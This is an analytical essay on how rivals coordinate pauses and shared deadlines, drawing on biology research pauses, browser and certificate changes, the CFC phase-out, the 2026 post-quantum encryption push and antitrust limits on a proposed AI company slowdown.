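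The influenza pause began after two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. Sixty days was too short, so they extended the pause until January 2013. When they lifted it, they said that scientists should still not resume in countries that had not settled their rules. This applied to work funded by the United States, which published its new rules the following month.

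Nobody has shown that a laboratory broke either pause. After the first one ended, however, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the guidelines then in force. In 1977, while racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, they used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The episode suggests that biologists, too, can be tempted to break rules to get ahead.

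### Why the scientists waited

Both pauses involved few laboratories. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the 39 signatories of 2012 included the leaders of the groups whose work had caused the alarm. Persuading a few dozen colleagues is easier than persuading hundreds of judges. But the test moratorium broke down with only three parties, so having few parties is not enough to make an agreement last.

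The scientists also had less to gain from cheating in secret. Biologists earn credit by publishing, and a paper has to explain what the researchers did. Colleagues and journal editors would have asked when they did it. A judge who secretly hires a clerk early, or a government that secretly prepares a nuclear test, can benefit without publishing anything. AI companies are more like the judges and governments, because they can profit from a model without publishing how or when they trained it.

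Short duration probably helped, but it was not essential. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months and the influenza pause a year, while the naval holiday lasted 15 years. Having a task to finish may have mattered more. The biologists knew they were waiting for a conference or a set of rules, and they could extend the pause while that work went on. The judges had to wait again every year and could not expect the temptation to go away.

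Funders could have enforced both pauses if necessary. The NIH paid for much of the research in question, so a laboratory that defied its colleagues risked losing its grants. The medical schools had similar power over hospitals in 1945 because they controlled the students' records. Nobody had such power over federal judges, who hold office for life, or over the nuclear states. A supplier of chips or computing power might be in the best position to enforce an AI pause.

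The scientists also gave up very little. They stopped a few kinds of experiment and continued the rest of their work, whereas a judge who waited could lose the best applicants of the year. Two successful pauses are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, particularly since both pauses had nearly all of them and no inspectors were looking for breaches.

| Agreement and parties | Stated end of the wait | Who moved first | How others found out | Outcome |
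|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns, 1945–51: US medical schools and hospitals | A set date each year | No clear early mover; hospitals pressed for instant answers once the date came | Students complained | The date mostly held, but the rush led to a central match |
| Law clerks, 2003–13: US federal judges | A set date each September in most years | Some appeals judges; the D.C. Circuit was the first prominent court to leave openly | Rumour and surveys, then a public notice | Collapse in 2013 |
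| Law clerks, from 2018: several appeals courts and individual judges | A set date each June | Judges who had never agreed, later mainly conservatives | Students and the press | Partial compliance, still running in 2026 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61: United States, Britain, Soviet Union | One year, then the end of 1959, then none | France from outside; the Soviet Union among the parties | Announcements and detectable explosions | 34 months without a test, then a rush of them |
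| Battleships, 1922–36: five naval powers | 1931, later extended to 1936 for three of them | Japan, by giving notice | Formal notice two years ahead | The holiday ran to its end, then building resumed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: molecular biologists | When scientists had assessed the risks | Nobody known | No known breach | Held; safety guidelines replaced it |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13: 39 researchers | 60 days, later extended | Nobody known | No known breach | Held for a year; work resumed under new rules |

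## Case histories of agreements to finish by a date

Browser makers, chemical companies and governments have also agreed to finish something by a shared date. The usual failure is finishing late, since finishing early doesn't break the agreement. In several cases one party set itself an earlier date, and sometimes the others had to follow.

### Four browsers drop an old protocol

On 15 October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each announced that their browsers would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 in the first half of 2020. The TLS protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The two versions dated from 1999 and 2006 and had known weaknesses, and few websites still needed them. The old versions accounted for 0.36 per cent of connections in Apple's Safari and about 1.2 per cent in Mozilla's Firefox.

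A browser maker that dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 alone would have risked losing users. If Firefox refuses to open a town hall's old website and Chrome opens it, the user may blame Firefox and switch. But if all four browsers refuse, the town hall has to update its site. The choice therefore resembled an assurance game. By announcing their plans on the same day, the four browser makers reassured each other and gave website owners more than a year's warning.

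Mozilla switched off both versions in Firefox on 10 March 2020, as the pandemic was closing offices. Later that month it switched them back on because some government websites with information about Covid-19 still depended on them, and it switched them off again at the end of June. Google put off the change from March to July. Microsoft did the same for its new Edge browser and kept both versions working in Internet Explorer until September 2022. Apple had planned to remove them from March 2020, but in 2021 it was still telling developers that removal would come in a future release.

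The companies missed the date but did not abandon the agreement. They gave a reason anyone could check, most announced a new date at once, and none gained much from the delay. Chrome, Firefox and the new Edge all finished within about four months of the original date. Apple took longer, as did Internet Explorer, which businesses used for old internal software.

### Apple shortens everyone's certificates

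A website proves its identity with a certificate, which it gets from a company called a certificate authority. A browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on the browser maker's list. Certificates expire, and a short life limits the damage if someone steals a site's key or if the site changes hands, but website owners then have to renew more often.

The certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. In September 2019 the Forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers and other software companies that voted supported it, but only 11 authorities did, while 20 opposed it and two abstained. Many of the authorities' customers did not want the extra work.

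In February 2020 Apple announced that Safari would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit and date over the following months, and in July the CA/Browser Forum wrote the limit into its rules.

Apple could do this because a website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor. Suppose Safari accepts certificates of up to 398 days and every other browser accepts 825. A shop that buys an 825-day certificate saves one renewal but loses its customers with iPhones. It will buy the shorter one, and no certificate authority can sell the longer one to a site that wants to reach the general public. The strictest browser therefore sets the limit for the whole web if it has too many users for websites to ignore. Safari had enough users to do this in 2020, with less than a fifth of the world's web browsing.

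The rule also carried little risk for Apple. It applied only to new certificates, so no working website failed on 1 September and Safari's users had no reason to leave. When the browser makers dropped the old versions of TLS, by contrast, they cut off websites that were already running. If one browser had moved first, only its users would have lost access to those sites.

Apple broke no promise, because the Forum's rules are a minimum and a browser maker may ask for more. Still, it had acted alone after the authorities won the vote. When Apple proposed much shorter certificate lifetimes in October 2024, the authorities had reason to think it might do so again, and they negotiated over the timetable. Apple's first draft would have cut lifetimes to 45 days in 2027. The version that passed in April 2025 cuts them to 47 days in 2029. Twenty-five authorities voted for it, none voted against and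 five abstained.

| In force from | Longest life of a new certificate | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days | Forum vote |
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, then Google, Mozilla and the Forum |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | Forum vote of April 2025 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | Forum vote of April 2025 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Forum vote of April 2025 |

The authorities probably voted almost unanimously for the gradual schedule because they preferred one they had endorsed to a sudden one from Apple. The vote is weak evidence that they had come to like short certificates. The gradual schedule helps website owners, who will have to renew about eight times a year by 2029 and need time to automate the work.

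### The ozone schedule

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a timetable in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Industrial countries would freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993, and halve it from mid-1998. Developing countries got ten more years.

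The Montreal Protocol had two of the features that theorists recommend. It took effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. Its members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so those countries would lose their CFC export markets among members.

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Three senators asked it to stop, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, although the new treaty required only a 50% cut.

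Other producers soon supported a full phase-out too, and in June 1990, in London, governments made a binding agreement to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries, after which China and India joined. In February 1992 the United States said that it would finish by the end of 1995, and in November, in Copenhagen, the members changed the shared date from 2000 to the start of 1996. By that date the industrial countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs for their own use, apart from a few purposes such as asthma inhalers.

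DuPont had planned to stop production at the end of 1994, a year before the deadline. In December 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue through 1995, because drivers with older air conditioning might otherwise face a shortage. Finishing early can harm customers who have counted on the later date, even when the agreement allows it.

### Why DuPont moved

DuPont said it was following the science. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful, and its announcement came nine days after the panel reported, which fits this account well.

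James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont also expected to profit. CFCs were an old product with many producers and thin margins, and brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments took the cheaper gases off the market. A phase-out would therefore hurt DuPont's smaller rivals more than DuPont. The company had begun to support international limits in 1986, well before the panel reported. It later opposed early phase-out dates for HCFCs, substitutes it sold that also damage ozone, though much less.

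Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, doubts the popular story that DuPont had a substitute waiting. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980 and still had to test the new chemicals and build factories for them, so it took a considerable risk when it called for an end to its own product.

Each account explains something that the others do not. The hope of profit explains why DuPont preferred limits on everyone to limits on American firms alone, which would have handed its market to European producers, but not why Heckert refused the senators and then reversed himself within three weeks. The panel's report explains the reversal, and it may have changed DuPont's commercial calculations as well as its view of the danger. Suppose a factory for substitutes costs 100 and brings in 300 if governments ban CFCs and nothing otherwise. The company should build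 it once it thinks a ban is more than one-third likely. The report made a ban more likely, and so did DuPont's announcement, because governments could no longer assume that the largest producer would fight them.

On this reading, DuPont had a stake in the substitutes but acted when new evidence persuaded it that the old product had no future, so it need not have been either generous or cynical.

### Rival dates for new encryption

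Most secure connections depend on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The migration to post-quantum cryptography replaces both with algorithms designed to resist such a computer. The new algorithms are used for encryption, since spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later, and for authentication, which proves that a website or software update is genuine.

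In the spring of 2026 Google announced that it had greatly improved the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. It kept the algorithm secret and published only a proof that it had one. On the same day the company Oratomic estimated that one type of quantum computer would need only about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine, to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Cloudflare (2026) reported both announcements on 7 April and wrote that they had prompted Google to set a 2029 deadline for its own migration to quantum-safe cryptography. Cloudflare adopted the same deadline. Microsoft brought its timeline forward at the end of June (Muncaster, *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*, 2026) and also chose 2029 (ServerNews, *Microsoft ускоряет внедрение постквантовой криптографии*, 2026).

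The three companies had read the same research, so they might have settled on similar dates without watching each other. But Cloudflare also concluded from Google's decision to prioritize authentication over encryption that Google must be worried about a working quantum computer as soon as 2030. Attackers can forge signatures only once such a machine exists, but they can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. A company's deadline can therefore influence its rivals because of what they think the company knows.

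### A joint call without a date

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography now in use. A few hours later a group of technology companies published two sentences supporting the advice. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that these companies had received private briefings first.

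The list of signatories changed during the evening. The Australian technology site techAU found that Cloudflare first named nine companies, including SpaceX. Cloudflare then cut SpaceX from its post, briefly leaving a garbled sentence, and ended with eight names. A post by Heather Adkins of Google still listed SpaceX after that. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that he had missed the request to join, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, offered to add the company back. OpenAI's version, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The confusion suggests that the companies put the statement together in a hurry. It did little harm because signatories had nothing specific to do, but companies agreeing to deadlines would need to know exactly who had signed.

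They asked organisations to migrate "as soon as possible" and gave no year. Three of the eight already had the same date, 2029, which they could have offered as a common target, but by then they may have thought it too late. An earlier date would have been awkward because outsiders would have used it to guess how serious the secret discoveries were. Prince encouraged such guessing when he promised, according to techAU, that Cloudflare's own timeline the next morning would give "some indication" of how much time the company thought was left.

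On 3 December Cloudflare moved its migration deadline from 2029 to 2027. It said AI-assisted research had given it a second reason to migrate, besides quantum computers, and cited the US agencies' statement and several months of its own risk analysis (Das 2026, *Big Tech's encryption alarm spurs reset calls amid rising AI security risks*).

| Who set the date | What has to be finished | Date |
|---|---|---|
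| Google, Microsoft | Their own migration | 2029 |
| Cloudflare, in April 2026 | Its own migration | 2029 |
| Cloudflare, in December 2026 | Its own migration | 2027 |
| US government | Key exchange in the most important federal systems | 2030 |
| US government | Digital signatures in the same systems | 2031 |
| US government | All federal agencies' migration | 2035 |
| British cybersecurity agency | Organisations' early migration | January 2031 |

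The American dates come from a June 2026 executive order (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The US standards agency NIST also plans to discourage the old algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Neither country changed its dates when the companies issued their warning. Britain's agency repeated its advice about January 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*, and the British and German authorities were among those who saw no immediate threat.

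Cloudflare may gain customers by finishing first. In April, Sharon Goldberg, one of its product directors, said that all customers, free and paying, would get the upgrade (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, 2026). Cloudflare is therefore unlikely to make a quick profit from selling the upgrade, but it could still gain reputation or market share in the longer term.

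### What Cloudflare needs from Chrome

Encryption is the easier half of Cloudflare's task, since it needs only a browser and a server that both support post-quantum algorithms. Most current browsers use them by default. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of the human traffic to its network used post-quantum encryption in October 2025. By December 2026 the share was 73 per cent. These gains came without a shared deadline, because a few browser makers could upgrade hundreds of millions of people in an ordinary software update.

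Progress is slower where thousands of separate owners have to act. Cloudflare usually sits between a visitor and the customer's own server, known as the origin server. Only 18 per cent of origin servers support post-quantum encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A visitor's data may therefore have post-quantum encryption between the visitor and Cloudflare, but only the old cryptography between Cloudflare and the origin.

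Authentication is harder because Cloudflare cannot complete it without the browser makers. A website's post-quantum certificate is useless if Chrome does not accept it. The new signatures are also so large that ordinary certificates containing them would slow down every connection. According to techAU, Google will therefore not admit such certificates to Chrome's public list. Google is backing Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs one short summary of a huge batch of certificates instead of each one separately.

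Cloudflare plans to issue such certificates itself from early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). For the certificates to be useful to the public, browser makers must add Cloudflare to their lists of trusted issuers, and it has applied to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates*). A slow review by any of the four could delay the launch.

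Google at least seems willing to hurry. About ten hours after Cloudflare's announcement, the Chrome team said in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that it was working with certificate authorities to make the new certificates available "very early next year". It also set a date that binds everyone else. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop accepting certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key and will show a full-page warning to visitors to sites that use them.

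This is a temporary step to stronger versions of the old cryptography, and it does not make a site post-quantum. But certificate authorities have 102 days to complete it, and they have no vote on it. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted the certificates and found that about 23 per cent of those in use depend on a P-256 authority, while Google estimates about 25 per cent. Only eight of the 43 companies on Chrome's list have P-256 keys, and three of them account for nearly all the affected certificates.

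Google's own certificate authority has the most work to do, accounting for 15.2 of the 23 percentage points. All nine keys it uses to issue elliptic-curve certificates are P-256 keys, so it has no spare set to switch to. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, is unaffected. Together, these facts are strong evidence against the idea that Google chose the date to raise its rivals' costs. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, takes the decision as a sign that Chrome's engineers know something worrying.

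The shorter certificate lifetimes that came out of the earlier dispute have made the new date easier to meet. Since March 2026, new certificates have lasted at most 200 days, so nearly all the affected ones will expire before Chrome's deadline, and most sites will get the replacement at an ordinary renewal. With the 825-day certificates of 2019, many owners would have had to replace a certificate with a year or more left.

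Mozilla has been more cautious. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, it promised to speed up but gave no date, and said it would talk to the affected authorities before announcing a plan for P-256. Mozilla's decision may not matter much, since an authority that satisfies Chrome will have replaced its P-256 keys anyway.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither the companies nor the government has said what the AI systems discovered, which algorithm is at risk, which companies made the discoveries, or how much time and computing power an attack would need. The NSA referred to more than one company. In its guidance, it tells operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved methods, but Matishak and Martin note that it does not describe any of them as broken.

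The official statements are also hard to reconcile. The NSA called the threat "significant" on the same day that it joined two other agencies in saying that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Mozilla's engineers suggest that the threat could be immediate but narrow, which would fit both statements. They assume that a well-funded government might now be able to break at least one common system, which would endanger a few valuable targets but not ordinary users. Nobody has told Mozilla what the discovery was, and it understands only that there has been a substantial advance in breaking a widely used system with ordinary computers.

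Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Google's choice suggests a narrower problem, because Chrome will keep accepting RSA keys and the larger elliptic curve P-384. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, had already read the NSA's list as a warning about 256-bit curves, and Hurst thinks Chrome's rule supports that reading.

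One discovery is public, but it probably did not prompt the warning. On 30 November Anthropic described a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum algorithms. An attack exploiting it would need a quantum computer and, at the key sizes now in use, would be considerably slower than existing methods, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Anthropic still recommends both algorithms, and the NSA still advises adopting them.

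Prince said the researchers had given the industry time to act before any technique became public, so there may be a real deadline that secrecy hides from most organisations. A hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment in 2027 or 2030 has to guess that deadline from what Cloudflare and Google do. In laboratory experiments, groups that did not know how much they had to contribute promised a lot and then gave too little. Organisations that don't know how long they have may do the same.

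### When the others followed

| Early date | What the others did |
|---|---|
| Mozilla drops old TLS on 10 March 2020 | Google and Microsoft postponed, and Mozilla reversed its change |
| Apple limits certificates to 398 days from September 2020 | Google, Mozilla and the whole industry followed within five months |
| DuPont announces a full CFC phase-out in March 1988 | Other producers followed, and governments agreed to it in 1990 |
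| Google chooses 2029 for its post-quantum migration | Cloudflare and Microsoft chose 2029 within a few months |
| Cloudflare chooses 2027 | Google sped up a related step the same day; Mozilla sped up without a date |

Apple's limit is the clearest case of one company getting the rest to follow. The certificate authorities had rejected the same limit five months before, and no new discovery had changed their minds. They followed because Apple controlled something they needed. In the ozone and encryption cases, alarming news reached everybody at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the early mover added. DuPont's announcement probably made it harder for other producers to argue that a full phase-out was impossible. Cloudflare's move to 2027 is too recent to judge, and Google may have settled on its Chrome date before it saw Cloudflare's.

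Mozilla's reversal shows how little a company in a weaker position can do. Keeping to its date in March 2020 would mainly have inconvenienced its own users, who could open the same government websites in another browser. Mozilla therefore couldn't finish until its larger rivals were ready to do the same.

An AI company that completes its safety audit early is closer to Mozilla's position than to Apple's if its customers can switch to another company's model. It would have more influence if it also ran the data centres or app store that its rivals use to reach customers, and refused to carry unaudited models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have some of this power. They could use it to enforce a shared safety deadline, but also to impose a date that suited their own products.

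## What competition law lets rivals agree

An agreement to wait can be illegal even if every party keeps it. Competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they sell, which includes agreeing not to launch products before a set date. It also includes agreeing not to improve a product, since customers get something worse than competition would have given them. Competition authorities welcome the temptation to break such agreements because it helps them uncover cartels.

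### Car makers and cleaner exhaust

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, buying patents on them or fitting them to cars, and that they had installed new equipment only on shared dates.

According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device that captures fumes from the engine's crankcase. At least some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. They later delayed an improved version of the device. In early 1964, the complaint said, they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. They managed to provide the controls for the 1966 models after outside firms produced devices of their own.

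The Justice Department charged that car makers had agreed that no company could install the equipment before the others. On that account, 1963 was the earliest date a company could add a safety measure, although a uniform installation date looks like a deadline for completing the work. Car makers had an argument for a uniform date, since a company that added the equipment alone would bear a cost its rivals avoided.

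The companies denied the charges and settled without a trial. The consent decree, which a federal court in Los Angeles approved that October, barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to install them on uniform dates. It also restricted their exchange of confidential research and their joint statements to regulators, and required them to license the relevant patents for free. Because no court tested the evidence, the case is a better guide to what prosecutors will challenge than to what the companies did.

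In the European Commission's case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group admitted that between 2009 and 2014 they had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks in diesel cars and on how far a car should go between refills. AdBlue is a urea solution that cleans exhaust by turning harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more of it cleans better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Through the agreement, each company assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it.

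In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part. The Commission had never before treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel, so it reduced the fines. The engineers could lawfully agree on some of what they had discussed, such as a standard filler neck for AdBlue, because a common design didn't stop anyone from building a cleaner car.

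### How US courts treat safety

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn limits on output this way, and that they could treat a joint pause as such a limit.

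Even if a court did weigh the effects, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

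Safety standards usually get the more lenient treatment if the process for setting them is fair. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association so that they could vote down a rival plastic product at its annual meeting, which they did by 394 votes to 390. A jury found one of the steel makers liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The association could lawfully decide which conduit was safe, but manufacturers could not pack its meeting to block a competitor's product.

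The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives rivals some protection. Courts must weigh the effects of joint research instead of condemning it automatically, and partners who register their venture risk only actual damages instead of triple. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. These protections fit a pause poorly because companies that stop work are not doing research together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds that the act offers only partial protection.

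Companies also lost their main guide to the law in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In the guidelines, issued in 2000, the agencies had promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members held no more than 20 per cent of the market. For joint research, the condition was instead that at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. A pause among all the leading AI companies would have met neither condition, so the withdrawal reduced certainty more for small research projects than for a general slowdown.

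The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had published no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The narrower 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity remains in place, and under it companies can usually exchange technical information about threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this could cover a newly discovered weakness in a model, but not necessarily talks about release dates or the pace of development.

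### Why the net-zero alliances emptied

Two climate alliances show that legal uncertainty can disrupt a joint timetable before any court has ruled. Eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021, and it grew to about 30 members. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their policies to net zero by 2050 and had to publish their first interim targets by 31 July 2023.

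Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance on 31 March 2023, saying that insurers could do very little together without material antitrust risk and that it would pursue its climate goals alone. Zurich left within days. On 15 May, 23 US state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioning whether the alliance was legal and demanding documents. By the end of the month, six of the eight founders had left. The alliance made targets optional that summer and closed in 2024.

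Antitrust risk plausibly explains the departures. They clustered around the letter, and insurers with large American businesses had much to lose. The approaching deadline may also have contributed, since a company that left in May did not have to publish a target in July. But Munich Re kept its own climate targets, which suggests that it objected to the joint promise more than to the climate work.

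The banks' departures look more political. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and all six stayed. They left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, shortly after Donald Trump's election. The law had not changed. In February 2025 Wells Fargo also dropped its own goal of net-zero lending by 2050. Fear of antitrust law cannot explain that decision, because a bank that sets a target alone has made no agreement with its rivals. The alliance shut down in October 2025.

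The two causes are hard to separate completely, since a new government can also make prosecution under existing law more likely. The legal danger was real. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of a lawsuit by Texas and other states go ahead against three fund managers accused of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production. Still, a member that wants to leave for other reasons can cite legal advice, which outsiders rarely see. One way to test that explanation is to see whether the member keeps doing alone what it had promised to do with the others.

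### Audits, pauses and caps

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI companies, so any ranking of the risks has to rest on older cases.

| Agreement | Closest comparison | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum audit by a set date, with everyone free to do more or finish sooner | Fair safety standards | Low |
| An audit that nobody may start early or exceed | Both car-maker cases | High |
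| No release until a model passes a safety test | A product standard | Moderate, higher if rivals control the test |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, who can tell all the companies to pause | An agreement through a go-between | Moderate to high |
| A shared pause until a set date | A limit on output | Very high |
| A permanent cap on capabilities | A limit on output and quality | Very high |

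The December 2026 completion deadlines for auditors and internal standards belong in the first row, as long as no company has promised to wait for the others. An early date that a company sets on its own is safer still, because the law on agreements does not apply to a company that acts alone. In the third row, the rivals still compete because a company that makes its model safe first can also release it first, whereas under a pause or a cap they would have agreed not to compete.

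Government involvement would not by itself make a pause legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse their price-fixing by pointing to officials who had known and tacitly approved. A White House meeting therefore offers less protection than a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for agreements that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. The government used the act this way for medical supplies in the pandemic. No one has tested whether an AI slowdown could qualify.

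How companies describe an agreement may also matter. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. They could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a result. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law permits restraints that a legitimate joint project needs. This is a reasonable defence of a month's delay while several companies test a shared danger, but a weaker defence of a pause without joint work.

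Felstead identifies a conflict between the law and the game theory. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies could more easily deny a vague understanding in court, but they could also break it more easily. Leniency rules add to the problem because, if a pause were an illegal cartel, the first company to report it could hope to escape punishment, as Daimler did, while its rivals were fined.

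Public statements alone may be enough to start a case. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call to slow down and the heads of the other three companies replied in support. The plaintiffs will have to show that these replies amounted to an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion or copy each other. This would be much easier to show if all four companies had accepted a shared date.

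### Requests for an exemption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult without government support. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he asked Washington for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might not cover a limit agreed in those conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

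OpenAI has been less worried. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work, and its chief lobbyist said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This is some evidence that fear of the law has not stopped companies from talking, though they might still be afraid to sign a pause.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Two days later Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. He was willing to meet any company with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas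 antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Guidance would limit only what the federal agencies do. Judges might find it persuasive, but subscribers and states could still sue. Companies can also ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security notes that this often takes months, so a 90-day pause could be over before the answer arrived.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, includes anonymous replies from a panel of competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies may trade off competition against safety at all after the engineers' case, and wanted guidance for that reason. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the replies are not a survey of the profession.

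The European Union has given even less of an answer. Its law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. Companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify since 2004, when the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU's only soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability. It requires that companies remain free to exceed the standard, a condition the AdBlue agreement would have failed. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, though courts need not follow it.

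A Commission spokesman said in September that he knew of no approach from Anthropic about its proposal, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the EU's competition chief thought competition in AI reduces risk. Huijts suggests in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they don't hinder new entrants.

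### Who gains from a slowdown

Ferguson accused the companies of asking for barriers that would keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the request a pretext for a cartel.

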